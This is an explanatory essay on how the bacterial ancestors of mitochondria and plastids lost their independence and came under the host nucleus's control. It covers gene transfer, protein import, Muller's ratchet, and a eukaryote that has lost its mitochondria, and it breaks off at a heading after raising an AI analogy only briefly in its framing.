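# Mitochondria, plastids and other bacteria that became subordinate to their hosts, and what they suggest about AI

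## The question and the biology behind it

Mitochondria are the compartments where the cells of animals, plants and fungi get most of their energy from food. Plastids, such as the green chloroplast, are the compartments where plants and algae carry out photosynthesis. Both descend from free-living bacteria that came to live inside other cells more than a billion years ago. They have lost most of their ancestors' genes, cannot survive outside the cell, and are passed on only if the cell reproduces.

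When one party needs another to survive, does it turn on that party once it can, or does it become part of it? Mitochondria and plastids may be examples of the second outcome. Their bacterial ancestors became indispensable to the cells around them, and almost no animal, plant or fungus could live without mitochondria today, but the bacteria were the ones that stopped being organisms in their own right. Many people expect the dependent party to turn, whether they have in mind a subordinate, a client state or, lately, an AI system that still needs people to keep it running.

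Bacteria have no intentions, so "turning on" a host here means that bacterial variants that multiply at the host's expense become common. "Absorption" means that such variants mostly fail to spread, while the bacterial lineage loses what it would need to live without the host.

### Cells inside cells

Bacteria and archaea are mostly single-celled organisms without a nucleus. They can look alike under a microscope, but they form separate branches of life. All other living things, from amoebae to oak trees and people, are made of eukaryotic cells. These cells keep most of their DNA in a nucleus, a compartment with its own membrane, and contain other specialized compartments called organelles. *Relationship troubles at the mitochondrial level* dates the first eukaryotic cell to roughly 1.5 to 1.8 billion years ago and traces it to a merger between a bacterium and a host that was possibly an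 archaeon.

An endosymbiont is an organism that lives inside the cells or body of another, the host. The term covers parasites as well as partners that benefit each other, and the textbook chapter *Endosymbiosis* (2022) points out that the same pair can shift between these relationships as its surroundings change.

A cell uses its genes to make proteins, which do most of its work, so it matters where the genes are. The ancestor of mitochondria probably had more than a thousand protein-coding genes. *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* (Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues, 2024) reports that no mitochondrial genome today encodes more than 66 proteins, and no plastid genome more than 240. Some of the missing genes disappeared. Others moved into the host's nucleus, a process biologists call endosymbiotic gene transfer. The host cell then makes proteins from these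 genes and delivers them to the organelle through channels in its membranes, a process called protein import. A typical mitochondrion receives about a thousand different proteins this way.

The few genes that remain in mitochondria and plastids are the best evidence that these structures were once bacteria. In the 1970s some biologists still explained the genes another way, proposing that the cell's own genome had split into clusters and that a membrane had formed around each. But mitochondria and plastids also have their own ribosomes, which assemble proteins, and these are of a bacterial type, whereas the ribosomes in the surrounding cell resemble those of archaea. Family trees of genes were decisive. Researchers build them by comparing the sequence of the same gene across many organisms and working out from the differences which share the more recent ancestor. On these trees, chloroplast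 genes fall among those of cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic bacteria, and mitochondrial genes fall among or beside those of another bacterial group, the alphaproteobacteria. Sato, in *Complex origins of chloroplast membranes with photosynthetic machineries*, credits early trees of this kind with overcoming the serious doubts that lasted until the mid-1970s. Researchers have not yet settled which bacterial branch gave rise to mitochondria.

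The hypothesis is much older than this evidence. The botanist Andreas Schimper raised it for plastids in a footnote in 1883, and the Russian biologist Constantin Mereschkowsky argued for it in detail in 1905, though he left out mitochondria and thought the nucleus came from a microbe. Paul Portier and Ivan Wallin later made the case for mitochondria, but they weakened it by claiming that mitochondria could grow outside the cell. Portier had almost certainly been watching contaminating bacteria. Cell biologists rejected endosymbiosis in print from the 1920s into the 1970s, as Martin, Garg and Zimorski (2015) recount in *Endosymbiotic theories for eukaryote origin*, and one of them called Mereschkowsky's scheme "an entertaining fantasy". Lynn Margulis, publishing as Lynn Sagan, revived the hypothesis for both organelles in 1967, in a paper that 15 journals had reportedly turned down. The discovery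 of DNA inside an alga's chloroplasts had given her new support. Gene trees later supported her account of both organelles, but not her further claim that the eukaryotic flagellum, the whip-like structure some cells use to swim, also began as a bacterium.

### Where an endosymbiont becomes an organelle

Biologists have proposed several ways to tell when a host has absorbed a bacterium, as happened with mitochondria, but these give different answers.

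The most widely accepted test for whether an endosymbiont has become an organelle dates to Cavalier-Smith and Lee in 1985. It requires that genes have moved from the endosymbiont to the host's nucleus and that the host sends their products back. The nitroplast, a nitrogen-fixing compartment in a marine alga, fails this test. It imports hundreds of proteins from the host, but none of the genes for them seem to have come from the nitroplast itself. Sørensen and colleagues therefore drop the requirement of gene transfer and look at what the imported proteins do. If the proteins replace essential functions that the endosymbiont has lost, the host and endosymbiont are genetically integrated and the endosymbiont has become an organelle. If the host supplies only nutrients, the endosymbiont should in theory be able to live outside the host in the right growth medium.

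Importing host proteins is not enough to make a bacterium an organelle. Some legumes send many small proteins into the nitrogen-fixing bacteria in their roots (the family numbers about 700 in one well-studied species), and these proteins make the bacteria swell and permanently stop dividing. Biologists don't count these bacteria as organelles, because each seedling has to pick up new ones from the soil, where their relatives live without the plant.

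Oborník (2019), in *In the beginning was the word*, thinks it is a mistake to look for a border between symbiotic bacteria and organelles. Bacteria inside insects can also use host proteins, be unable to live alone and be essential to their hosts, so he would classify mitochondria and plastids as bacteria as long as they keep any DNA. He answers the suggestion that one transferred gene makes an organelle by saying that a patient who needs a missing protein supplied from outside is still human. This analogy is a fair reply to a one-gene threshold, but it is weaker for a compartment that needs a thousand proteins from outside, including the ones that copy its DNA.

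Synchronized division is another candidate. In some single-celled hosts, the endosymbiont divides in step with the cell, so each daughter cell gets a fixed number. This is a good sign of close integration, but it does not reliably accompany the other signs. When Sørensen and colleagues described three such hosts, researchers had demonstrated the import of hundreds of proteins in only two of them.

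Gruber (2019), in *What's in a name?*, instead asks whether the two partners could still evolve into new species separately. An endosymbiont that can move between hosts, or swap genes with bacteria from other hosts, has an evolutionary history of its own. A mitochondrion has almost none, because it stays with its eukaryotic lineage. The test has the advantage of not depending on mechanism, but Gruber concedes that it is hard to apply, because it requires showing that separate speciation never happens. Certain insect endosymbionts appear to pass the test, although other bacteria have replaced endosymbionts of that kind in related insects.

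Much of the debate over what counts as an organelle is about which of several properties, usually found together, should define the term. For comparing cases, it is enough to use "organelle" for a former endosymbiont that relies on many proteins encoded in the host's nucleus and reproduces only with the host. This definition includes mitochondria and plastids but excludes the bacteria in bean roots.

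The dispute is partly about terminology, but it is also about the order of events. Many of the proteins that hosts send into endosymbionts did not originally come from the endosymbiont, which led the biologist Eva Nowack to suggest that import begins early, as a way for the host to control the endosymbiont. Sørensen and colleagues build on this with a scenario in which control leads to dependence. The host first sends in proteins that alter the bacterium's growth or behaviour, and eventually sends in one that does a job the bacterium already does. The bacterium's own gene for that job is then redundant, so mutations can destroy it without harming the bacterium. Once the gene is lost, the bacterium cannot do without the imported protein. The researchers call the scenario plausible on limited data, which seems right, because few endosymbionts have had their proteins surveyed.

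### What inheritance changes

An endosymbiont can spread between unrelated hosts, as an infection does (horizontal transmission), or pass from a host to its offspring, usually through the egg (vertical transmission). The route affects what natural selection favours.

If a bacterium moves freely between insects, a variant that multiplies fast and sickens its host can still become common, provided it infects other insects before the first one dies. The same variant is at a disadvantage if the bacterium passes only from mother to offspring, because a mother that dies early or lays fewer eggs leaves fewer copies of it. Natural selection then favors a variant that helps her lay more eggs, without any agreement or goodwill between bacterium and host.

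Hoffmann and Cooper (2024), in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, describe newly acquired endosymbionts as mostly parasitic and vertical transmission as a push towards mutual benefit. Within a few decades, one strain of *Wolbachia*, a bacterium common in insects, went from lowering a fruit fly species' egg output to raising it. But vertical transmission does not guarantee cooperation. *Wolbachia* still regularly jumps between host species despite its very old association with insects, and how much an endosymbiont harms or helps its host often depends on temperature, diet or the presence of enemies.

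Vertical transmission at its limit produces shared reproductive fate, in which one partner leaves descendants only if the other does. Human mitochondria die with the body and are passed on only through a woman's children, whereas gut bacteria can colonize other people and even outlive their host. An organism can have an obligate dependence on a partner, meaning that it cannot live or reproduce without it, even if the partner does not share its fate. Many corals cannot complete their life cycle without the algae in their tissues, but the algae survive more easily on their own, and in many coral species each new generation picks up its algae from the sea.

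Even in mitochondria, selection does not always favor what is good for the host. Mitochondria are usually inherited only from the mother, so harm to males does not directly affect selection on them. A cell also contains many copies of the mitochondrial genome, and a defective copy that replicates faster than the rest can spread within the cell even though it harms the organism.

*Endosymbiosis* describes how a host and its endosymbiont could become permanently joined without either benefiting. Suppose the host loses a function that the endosymbiont happens to supply, and a single gene that the endosymbiont needs moves to the host's nucleus. Neither can then leave. Because the result is slightly harmful, it is most likely in small populations, where chance can override weak selection. The chapter presents this as a plausible account of how mitochondria became permanent, but other biologists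 prefer accounts in which the host benefited from the start.

### Muller's ratchet

Life inside a host also tends to damage the endosymbiont's genome. The reason is Muller's ratchet, a process that affects populations that reproduce without recombination (the mixing of genes from different individuals).

In such a population, usually only a small group carries the fewest harmful mutations. Their offspring inherit all of their parent's mutations, plus any new ones. Eventually, by chance, no member of the group leaves offspring with as few mutations as it has, and the group disappears. Only a rare mutation that reverses or compensates for an earlier one can make up for the loss. The second-best group is now the best, and the same thing can happen to it. Each such loss is one click of the ratchet. In populations that do recombine, two parents with different mutations can produce offspring with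 fewer than either, so the loss can be reversed.

Muller's ratchet turns faster in small populations, because the group with the fewest harmful mutations may consist of only a handful of individuals. If this continues until the average individual cannot replace itself, the population shrinks, chance has a stronger effect, and the lineage can die out. Vertical transmission creates these conditions, because few endosymbionts get through to each offspring and they rarely meet others with different genes. In mammals, the effective number of mitochondrial genomes that a mother passes on is only about 2 to 10.

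A short calculation in *Endosymbiosis* gives an idea of the scale. Selection can remove a harmful mutation only if the disadvantage it causes is larger than about 1/*N*, where *N* is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals whose genes count towards future generations. At sites where mutations make no difference, genetic variation settles at about 2*Nu*, with *u* the mutation rate. Dividing the figure for mitochondrial genes by the figure for nuclear genes gives

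(*N*ₘ × *u*ₘ) / (*N*ₙ × *u*ₙ)

where the subscripts stand for mitochondrial and nuclear. In humans the measured ratio of variation is about 5.5, and mitochondrial DNA mutates about 2,700 times as fast as nuclear DNA. So *N*ₘ/*N*ₙ is 5.5/2,700, or about 0.002, and chance is some 500 times as powerful in the mitochondrion as in the nucleus. The human mutation rate comes from family pedigrees and is far out of line with other animals, where direct measurements run from about 9 to 97 times the nuclear rate, so the 500 deserves some suspicion. For insects and their relatives the same sum gives 0.025, and for the few single-celled species with data it gives 0.1. The direction is the same throughout.

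The damage is visible in mitochondrial transfer RNAs, small molecules that carry building blocks to the ribosome. The paired stretches that hold them in shape have 40 to 90 percent of the binding strength of their nuclear counterparts. Still, mitochondria have lasted well over a billion years without a general collapse. The movement of genes to the nucleus probably helped, since recombination there can rid them of harmful mutations. An endosymbiont whose host has not taken over its genes lacks this protection.

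### Four questions for every case

Dependence, then, covers several relations that can run in different directions within one pair. Four questions help to keep them apart.

The two partners may differ in whether they could live without each other, as corals and their algae do, and this may change with time.

A host can feed an endosymbiont without controlling its reproduction. Under nuclear control, genes in the host's nucleus regulate when the endosymbiont grows and divides. Legumes have a good deal of this control over their bacteria, even though free-living relatives of those bacteria need no host.

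An endosymbiont with a full genome might in principle return to independent life, but one that has lost the genes for copying its own DNA could not, however favourable the conditions outside the host.

A host and its endosymbiont may both be unable to live alone, yet one may be less secure because it is easier to replace. The single-celled *Euplotes* take up endosymbionts mainly from outside and often exchange one for another, as Karnkowska, García-Cunchillos and Sałek (2026) report in *Living together*. The host lineage continues with the new bacterium, but an old one that has lost the genes for independent life has no comparable way to find a new host.

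## Mitochondria: how a bacterium came under the control of the nucleus

The bacterium that became the mitochondrion copied its own DNA and divided without help, but a mitochondrion in a human cell needs proteins encoded by genes in the nucleus to do either. Biologists have worked out much of what happened in between. They still disagree about how the bacterium and its host first came together, and so about which was exploiting the other.

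### The two partners

The host was probably a relative of the Asgard archaea, a group discovered in 2015 in sediment near a deep-sea vent. The review *Asgard archaea* reports that Asgard genomes contain hundreds of genes previously known only in eukaryotes. *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria* reports that about half of all eukaryotic genes group with Asgard genes.

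Forterre (2025) questions the usual view that the closest relatives of eukaryotes are the Heimdallarchaeia, a group of Asgard archaea. In *Extensive lateral gene transfer between proto‐eukaryotes and Heimdallarchaeia*, he went through the gene trees one at a time and found eukaryotes next to the Heimdallarchaeia in only a minority of them. He suggests that the ancestors of eukaryotes lived close to these archaea and picked up genes from them. The bacterial partner is less controversial, since all current accounts derive mitochondria from an alphaproteobacterium.

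No fossil records the merger, so its date has to be estimated from genes. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025) did this with duplicated genes in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*. The two copies of a duplicated gene slowly accumulate different mutations, so the number of differences gives a rough age for the duplication once the mutation rate has been calibrated with fossils. They estimated that the host's ancestors split from the other archaea about 3.05 to 2.79 billion years ago, and that the ancestors of mitochondria split from other bacteria about 2.37 to 2.13 billion years ago.

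Soon after the second split, duplicated genes from the bacterium began to accumulate. Duplicates often persist in eukaryotes but seldom in bacteria, so Kay and colleagues conclude that the partnership was under way by about 2.2 billion years ago. The last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes, which already had mitochondria, lived 1.80 to 1.67 billion years ago. That leaves about 400 to 500 million years for the bacterium to become an organelle. Earlier studies of the same type dated the bacterial split anywhere from 2.7 to 0.9 billion years ago, so these dates are less certain than their precision suggests.

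The order of events looks more certain. Kay and colleagues found that 85 percent of the duplications in the host's archaeal genes came before the merger, including duplications in genes for the cell's internal skeleton, for traffic between its compartments and for proteins that now work in the nucleus. Chen, Stefely and colleagues (2026) found a similar order in *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life*. They used the lengths of branches on gene trees to estimate when each protein joined the cell. On average, mitochondrial proteins joined later than those of the nucleus and the internal skeleton. The method also correctly placed plastids after mitochondria.

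If this is right, the bacterium entered a cell that already had at least the beginnings of a nucleus. But the complex host is inferred from genes, and no living cell preserves an intermediate stage. Imachi, Nobu and colleagues (2026), in *Eukaryotes’ closest relatives are internally simple syntrophic peptidotrophic archaea*, grew two strains of Heimdallarchaeia in the laboratory and found that the cells have little internal structure. These strains have had almost three billion years to change since their ancestors parted from ours, so their simplicity doesn't rule out a complex host, but it doesn't support one either.

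### Prey, parasite or partner

The simplest account of the first contact is that the host swallowed the bacterium that became the mitochondrion and failed to digest it. On this account, the host exploited the bacterium from the beginning.

This account needs a host that could engulf other cells, which is difficult for a cell. Kay and colleagues date the proteins that build branched filaments, which modern eukaryotes use for engulfing, to roughly 2.9 to 2.1 billion years ago. The cell's digestive compartments seem to have developed at about the same time as the merger, but the dates are too coarse to show which came first. A reply to their study, *Eukaryogenesis*, raises the separate problem of how a predator becomes a metabolic partner of its prey. This problem does not arise if the two cells were already exchanging nutrients and one took in the other by accident.

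A second account reverses the roles and makes the bacterium a parasite that fed on the host's ATP, the small molecule that powers most of the work in a cell. Early gene trees supported this by placing mitochondria near the Rickettsiales, a group of bacteria that live as parasites inside eukaryotic cells and include the cause of typhus. Some of them have a transport protein that takes in ATP from the host. In *Relationship troubles at the mitochondrial level*, the biologist Rachel James adds that mitochondria have no cell wall, and that some disease-causing bacteria shed theirs to escape detection. She rightly calls this support speculative.

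More recent evolutionary trees, including Kay and colleagues' tree, put mitochondria beside all or nearly all of the alphaproteobacteria instead of among the Rickettsiales, so the habits of the Rickettsiales are weak evidence about the ancestor of mitochondria. That ancestor could still have been a parasite, but these trees remove the main reason for thinking so.

In the third family of accounts, the partners lived on each other's products, a relationship biologists call syntrophy. The best-known version is the hydrogen hypothesis, which William Martin and Miklós Müller published in 1998. They proposed that the host was a methanogen, an archaeon that makes methane from hydrogen, and that the bacterium gave off hydrogen as waste. In their account, neither cell was obviously exploiting the other, and if anything the host was the first to need its partner.

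The details of the hydrogen hypothesis now look doubtful. *Gene ancestries reveal diverse microbial associations during eukaryogenesis* finds that the Asgard ancestor may not have been a methanogen. Imachi and colleagues had to grow their archaea with methanogens, so in those cultures the partners make the methane. The hypothesis also puts the merger at the start of eukaryotic evolution, which the gene dates contradict.

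The general idea has better support. The living archaea closest to eukaryotes depend on exchange with other microbes, and Chen and colleagues infer that early mitochondria had enzymes for producing hydrogen when oxygen was scarce. The amoeba *Acanthamoeba* still has such enzymes, and its mitochondria give off hydrogen when deprived of oxygen. But most of the 137 alphaproteobacterial genomes that Chen and colleagues examined lack the genes for these enzymes, so it isn't certain that the original bacterium brought them.

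In another version, the bacterium used up oxygen that was poisonous to the host. This is less plausible if the host could already use oxygen, since it would have had less need of a partner to remove it. The evidence from living Asgards is mixed. Kathryn Appler, Brett Baker and colleagues found that the Asgards closest to eukaryotes live in places with oxygen and have many metabolic pathways that use it, according to Technology Networks' *Study Suggests Oxygen-Using Microbes Enabled Evolution of Eukaryotes*. The strains that Imachi and colleagues grew can live only without oxygen. Both findings may be right, since a group this old probably contains species of both kinds.

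The idea that the two cells benefited each other through exchange has the most support at present, and it is compatible with the idea that one engulfed the other. None of the accounts explains by itself why the bacterium ended up under the host's control, because it could have lost the same genes whether it began as an undigested meal, a parasite or a supplier of waste hydrogen.

### How the bacterium lost its independence

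Most of the loss happened early. Of the bacterium's thousand or more protein-coding genes, no more than about 69 remained in the mitochondrion by the time of the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes, according to *Cytonuclear integration and coevolution* (Sloan, Warren and colleagues, 2018). Many of the others were redundant because the host cell already supplied what they provided, so mutations could destroy them without harm.

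After that, gene loss varied between lineages. The mitochondria of the single-celled alga *Chromera velia* have only two protein-coding genes left. The ancestors of most animals had 13 left, and that set has hardly changed in hundreds of millions of years.

Some genes survived by moving to the nucleus. When a mitochondrion breaks down, it releases fragments of DNA, and the cell's repair machinery occasionally splices one into a chromosome. Most of these fragments do nothing and eventually disappear. For a gene in a fragment to work, it has to acquire the control sequences that switch on nuclear genes. If the mitochondrion still needs the gene's protein, the gene usually also needs an extra sequence that directs the protein back there. For a time the cell has two working copies, and the transfer is complete only when the mitochondrial copy is lost. Sloan and colleagues note that this can take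 tens of millions of years.

The traffic runs almost entirely one way. A cell has many copies of its mitochondrial genome, and they often break open, while the nucleus rarely sheds DNA into the mitochondria. The biologist Ford Doolittle compared the result to a ratchet. Each transferred gene has a small chance of making another gene redundant, and there is almost no route back. Nuclear control could have grown in this way even if it brought the cell no advantage. (Biologists have measured how often the DNA moves, and have ideas about why a few genes stay behind, mostly from work on plastids.)

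Moving genes to the nucleus would have been fatal without a way to return their products to the mitochondrion. Mitochondria have two membranes, each with its own channels. The host's ribosomes make proteins in the cytosol, the fluid outside the cell's compartments. Most proteins bound for the interior of the mitochondrion begin with a short tail that works as an address label. Receptors on the outer membrane bind the label, and the protein threads through the TOM complex (translocase of the outer membrane), then through a TIM complex in the inner membrane. The voltage across the inner membrane draws the positively charged label inwards. Enzymes inside cut off the label, and the protein folds into its working shape.

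Kay and colleagues estimate that the duplications that produced parts of the TIM machinery happened between about 2.24 and 1.99 billion years ago. They are among the earliest duplications in genes from the bacterium. Their early dates fit the suggestion that hosts start sending in proteins early, although they give only a maximum age for the working channels.

Once the channels existed, imported proteins could change the organelle further without any of its genes moving to the nucleus. Sloan and colleagues suggest that a few host proteins got in by accident. If one did the same work as a mitochondrial gene, that gene could have been lost, as in the scenario of Sørensen and colleagues. Selection would then have favored more reliable import of the substitute. Sloan and colleagues call this a protein-import ratchet. They offer it as a baseline against which to look for other causes, and acknowledge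 that it can't be the full explanation.

The host also supplied the protein through which it draws energy from the mitochondrion. This protein, the ADP/ATP carrier, is abundant in the mitochondrion's inner membrane, though a free-living bacterium would have no use for a protein that lets its ATP escape. The carrier takes in one molecule of ADP, which is left over when the cell uses ATP, and releases one molecule of ATP. Because the exchange is one for one, the supply of ATP follows the cell's demand. The carrier is encoded by a nuclear gene and belongs to a family of transport proteins that bacteria generally lack. *From Endosymbiont to Host-Controlled Organelle* includes it, along with the import machinery, among the additions that turned the bacterium into an organelle. The protein that lets *Rickettsia* take ATP from its host is unrelated to the carrier, so even if the ancestor of mitochondria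 began as an energy parasite, mitochondria now export ATP through a different protein.

### Thirteen proteins out of more than a thousand

Human mitochondrial DNA is a ring of about 16,600 base pairs. It encodes 13 proteins, all of them parts of the apparatus that makes ATP, and 24 RNA molecules that help to build them (Xu, Jian and colleagues, 2026, *Mitochondria and Epigenetic Regulation*). Chen and colleagues count 1,135 different proteins in human mitochondria, so nuclear genes encode about 99 percent of them.

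Most of these nuclear genes did not come from the bacterium. Earlier reconstructions, which Chen and colleagues review, traced only 14 to 16 percent of human mitochondrial proteins, about 160 to 180, to the ancestral bacterium. The review *Mitoproteomics* gives 15 to 20 percent. *The Dual Origin of the Yeast Mitochondrial Proteome* (Karlberg, Canbäck and colleagues, 2000) found that a tenth of yeast mitochondrial proteins were clearly alphaproteobacterial and that half had no recognizable bacterial relative.

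Chen and colleagues also give a much higher figure, 70 percent, but that is the share of human mitochondrial proteins whose ancestors were already working in the mitochondria of the last common ancestor of eukaryotes, wherever they first came from. Among the bacteria and archaea that contributed to that early mitochondrion, alphaproteobacteria contributed the most, but they made only about 15 percent of such contributions.

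The low estimates may somewhat understate the ancestor's contribution. Bacteria exchange genes freely, so the ancestor of mitochondria may have carried genes that now look as if they came from some other group. Relationships this old are also hard to detect in the sequences. Still, the host rebuilt the mitochondrion largely with proteins from elsewhere, and the estimates would have to be very wrong for most of its proteins to have come from the bacterial ancestor.

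Not all of the bacterium's genes stayed with the organelle. Some of the earliest to duplicate now encode proteins that work outside it, including proteins that repair the DNA in the nucleus. As lineages of DNA, these genes benefited from the merger. They have passed into every branch of eukaryotic life and are now copied along with the host's own genes.

### Copying, division and destruction

The nucleus encodes the machinery that copies mitochondrial DNA. In animals, an enzyme called Twinkle unwinds the DNA and another, DNA polymerase gamma, builds the new strands. Sloan and colleagues report that machinery derived from phages (viruses that infect bacteria) has replaced the bacterium's original machinery. A mitochondrion cut off from the nucleus could not copy its 13 protein-coding genes even if all of them were intact.

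The nucleus also affects how much mitochondrial DNA a cell maintains. Mitochondria regularly join together and split apart, and nuclear-encoded proteins called mitofusins carry out part of the joining. Xu and colleagues report that removing mitofusins made cells copy less mitochondrial DNA, and the amount fell sharply. This happened both in dividing cells and in the hearts of young animals.

The change of control shows most clearly in how mitochondria divide. A typical bacterium divides using a ring of the protein FtsZ, which assembles on the inner side of its membrane. Animal mitochondria no longer have FtsZ. Instead, the host cell makes a dynamin-related protein, called Drp1 in humans, which assembles in the cytosol around the outside of the mitochondrion and tightens until the mitochondrion splits in two. The cell can adjust division to its own state by attaching chemical groups to Drp1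 that switch it on or off. New mitochondria still come only from existing ones.

The cell can also destroy mitochondria, a process called mitophagy. Its best-studied form depends on two nuclear-encoded proteins, PINK1 and Parkin. In a healthy mitochondrion, the voltage across the inner membrane draws PINK1 in through the TOM and TIM channels. Enzymes cut it up and the cell disposes of the remains, so little accumulates. In a damaged mitochondrion, the voltage falls, import stalls, and PINK1 builds up on the outer surface, where it activates Parkin. Parkin attaches many copies of a small protein, ubiquitin, to the surface. These tags attract a membrane that closes around the mitochondrion and delivers it to the cell's digestive compartment.

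The import channels thus also serve as a test of whether the mitochondrion works. Inherited faults in PINK1 or Parkin cause an early-onset form of Parkinson's disease. Xu and colleagues also describe a rare human mitofusin variant that disturbs Parkin-dependent mitophagy, and mice given the variant develop progressive heart disease. The test is far from perfect, because it responds to the loss of voltage rather than to defects in the DNA. Cells have other routes to mitophagy, but harmful mitochondrial genomes still spread.

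This machinery evolved in stages. Chen and colleagues find that the import channels and the apparatus for making ATP mostly date back to the mitochondria of the last common ancestor, whereas many of the human proteins for division and mitophagy evolved later, in animals. Nuclear control kept growing long after the bacterium could no longer leave its host.

### What the host lost

"Subordination" is a fair word for the mitochondrion's reproduction. As a description of the whole relationship it leaves out what happened to the host.

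Archaea and bacteria make much of their ATP at the membrane that encloses the cell. The host's descendants stopped doing this and came to rely on mitochondria to make that ATP, as well as for iron–sulfur clusters, small groups of atoms that many essential proteins need to function. *Endosymbiosis* identifies these as the host's losses in its account of how the two partners became permanently joined.

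Some biologists think that the host gained far more than it lost. Nick Lane and William Martin argued in 2010 that only mitochondria could have supplied the energy for large, complex cells. On that view, the host became dependent on mitochondria but gained an enormous advantage. *Endosymbiosis* disputes this. Eukaryotic cells do not grow faster than bacteria of similar size, and some eukaryotes with no ATP-producing mitochondria still have elaborate internal structures. The gene dates also count against the claim that complexity required mitochondria, since much of the host's complexity seems to have come first. Mitochondria may still have been useful to the early host. But a host can become unable to live without an endosymbiont simply by losing its other way of doing what the endosymbiont does, so its dependence doesn't show how much it gained.

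The host's membranes changed as well. Archaea and bacteria build their membranes from different lipids, and eukaryotes have the bacterial type. The gene trees of Kay and colleagues suggest that some of the genes for making these lipids came from bacteria other than the ancestor of mitochondria.

Most researchers favor an archaeal host, but nobody has excluded the syntrophy hypothesis of Purificación López-García and David Moreira. In their account, a different bacterium first took in the Asgard archaeon, which became the nucleus, and the ancestor of mitochondria joined later. The nucleus, the controlling partner, would then itself be a former endosymbiont. *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* notes that such a scheme accounts for the bacterial membranes of eukaryotes but needs two mergers where simpler schemes need one. If the hypothesis were true, living inside another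 cell would not by itself determine which partner loses its independence.

James objects more broadly to the picture of mitochondria as "compliant organelles", because they send chemical signals that affect which genes the nucleus switches on, and they can trigger apoptosis, the process by which a cell kills itself. In one signalling route that Xu and colleagues describe, mitochondria release citrate, which enzymes outside them convert into acetyl-CoA. Other enzymes use acetyl-CoA to loosen the packaging of DNA in the nucleus, which makes genes easier to read. Loss of mitochondrial DNA alters this packaging at particular genes.

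Mitochondria influence the nucleus, but it is much less clear that they do so as a separate party. Nuclear genes encode the enzymes that make citrate. Chen and colleagues find that few of the human mitochondrial proteins for apoptosis go back to the last common ancestor's mitochondria, so the ability to kill the cell seems to be mostly something animals added rather than inherited from bacteria. Mitochondria can also have that ability without having interests that conflict with the cell's. The 13 proteins that mitochondrial DNA still encodes are an exception, because selection can act on that DNA separately.

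### A eukaryote without mitochondria

Some hosts have become less dependent on their mitochondria. Several lineages that live with little oxygen no longer use oxygen to make ATP, and in the five of these that Chen and colleagues examined, the mitochondria have lost all their DNA. The gut parasite *Giardia* has a remnant mitochondrion with 59 proteins, all encoded by nuclear genes. Hosts probably still maintain these organelles because they assemble iron–sulfur clusters. This is the only biosynthetic function common to all the reduced mitochondria studied by 2019, according to *On the Origin of Iron/Sulfur Cluster Biosynthesis in Eukaryotes*.

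*Monocercomonoides exilis*, a single-celled organism from the guts of chinchillas, appears to have lost its mitochondria entirely. It eats bacteria and swims with four flagella. It makes its ATP by glycolysis, the breakdown of sugar in the cytosol, which requires no mitochondrion. Its internal structure is otherwise normal for a eukaryote.

*Monocercomonoides* makes iron–sulfur clusters with a system called SUF, whose genes its ancestors acquired from bacteria. SUF works in the cytosol. When researchers put the genes for two SUF proteins into yeast and the parasite *Trichomonas*, the proteins stayed in the cytosol instead of entering the mitochondria or their remnants. A relative, *Paratrimastix pyriformis*, has both SUF genes and a reduced mitochondrion, so the ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* probably had both for a time, as *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* argues. Once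 SUF had taken over making the clusters, the mitochondrion had no essential job left, and mutations could remove it.

The host lineage survived without its mitochondrion, but no mitochondrion is known to have returned to independent life. Although the two had depended on each other, their prospects differed because the host could acquire a replacement from another bacterium, while the mitochondrion had no other source of a nucleus.

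Absence is hard to prove, but the claim has survived several checks. The discoverers reported in *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* that electron microscopes had shown no such organelle and that the genome appeared to contain no genes for mitochondrial proteins. About 1.5 percent of the sequence was still unreadable, so Treitli, Peña-Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *High quality genome assembly of the amitochondriate eukaryote Monocercomonoides exilis*, sequenced the genome again in much longer pieces.

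Chen and colleagues then used a computer model to predict which proteins from 203 eukaryotes belong in mitochondria. *Monocercomonoides*, which has no mitochondrion or remnant of one, had the fewest candidates, 23, and none of them had the usual signal that directs proteins to mitochondria. A few stray candidates are not surprising. *A mitochondrion-free eukaryote contains proteins capable of import* shows that some *Monocercomonoides* proteins can enter another species' mitochondrial remnant.

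The same test gave weaker support for total loss in a second proposed case, *Skoliomonas litria*. This species had 44 candidates, including two with address labels and a relative of the protein that forms the TOM channel. Chen and colleagues suspect that it still has a very small mitochondrion that nobody has seen.

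## Plastids: gene transfer measured as it happens

The cyanobacterium that became plastids moved into a eukaryotic cell that already had mitochondria. Plants and many algae descend from that cell. Their plastids include chloroplasts, the plastids that store starch in potatoes, and those that hold the orange pigment in carrots.

Plastids are younger than mitochondria, because only some eukaryotes descend from the cell that acquired them. The oldest widely accepted fossil from a lineage with plastids is *Bangiomorpha*, a red alga about 1.05 billion years old. If the gene-based dates for the last common ancestor of eukaryotes are right, a cell acquired the cyanobacterium that became the plastid between about 1.8 and 1.05 billion years ago.

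The plastids of land plants typically have about 80 protein-coding genes left. Sheppard (2009), in *Endosymbiotic Evolution*, cites an estimate of more than 3,000 genes for their ancestor, and *Patterns of Genomic Integration of Nuclear Chloroplast DNA Fragments in Plant Species* gives a figure of more than 5,000 for modern cyanobacteria.

Many of the missing genes are in the nucleus. In 2002 William Martin and colleagues compared the genes of *Arabidopsis*, a small weed standard in plant genetics, with those of three cyanobacteria, 16 other bacteria and archaea, and yeast. They counted a gene as cyanobacterial if its only recognizable relatives were in cyanobacteria, or if it grouped with cyanobacterial genes on a family tree. By this test, about 18 percent of the plant's nuclear genes, or some 4,500, came from the ancestor of plastids. Only about half of these seemed to encode proteins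 that are sent to the plastid.

A 2008 analysis by Deusch and colleagues, which Sheppard also describes, compared genes with those of nine cyanobacteria and 215 other bacteria and archaea. It traced about 14 percent to cyanobacteria in *Arabidopsis* and in each of three other species. Including more bacteria makes it more likely that a gene's closest match will be something other than a cyanobacterium, so the first count probably included some false matches. *Plastid genes in motion* (Zhong, Kuijl-van den Berg and Chung, 2026) still gives 18 percent, but the lower figure is based on more data. Neither figure measures the number of separate transfers, since a gene that arrived once may have been duplicated many times in the nucleus.

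### A gene that works only in the nucleus

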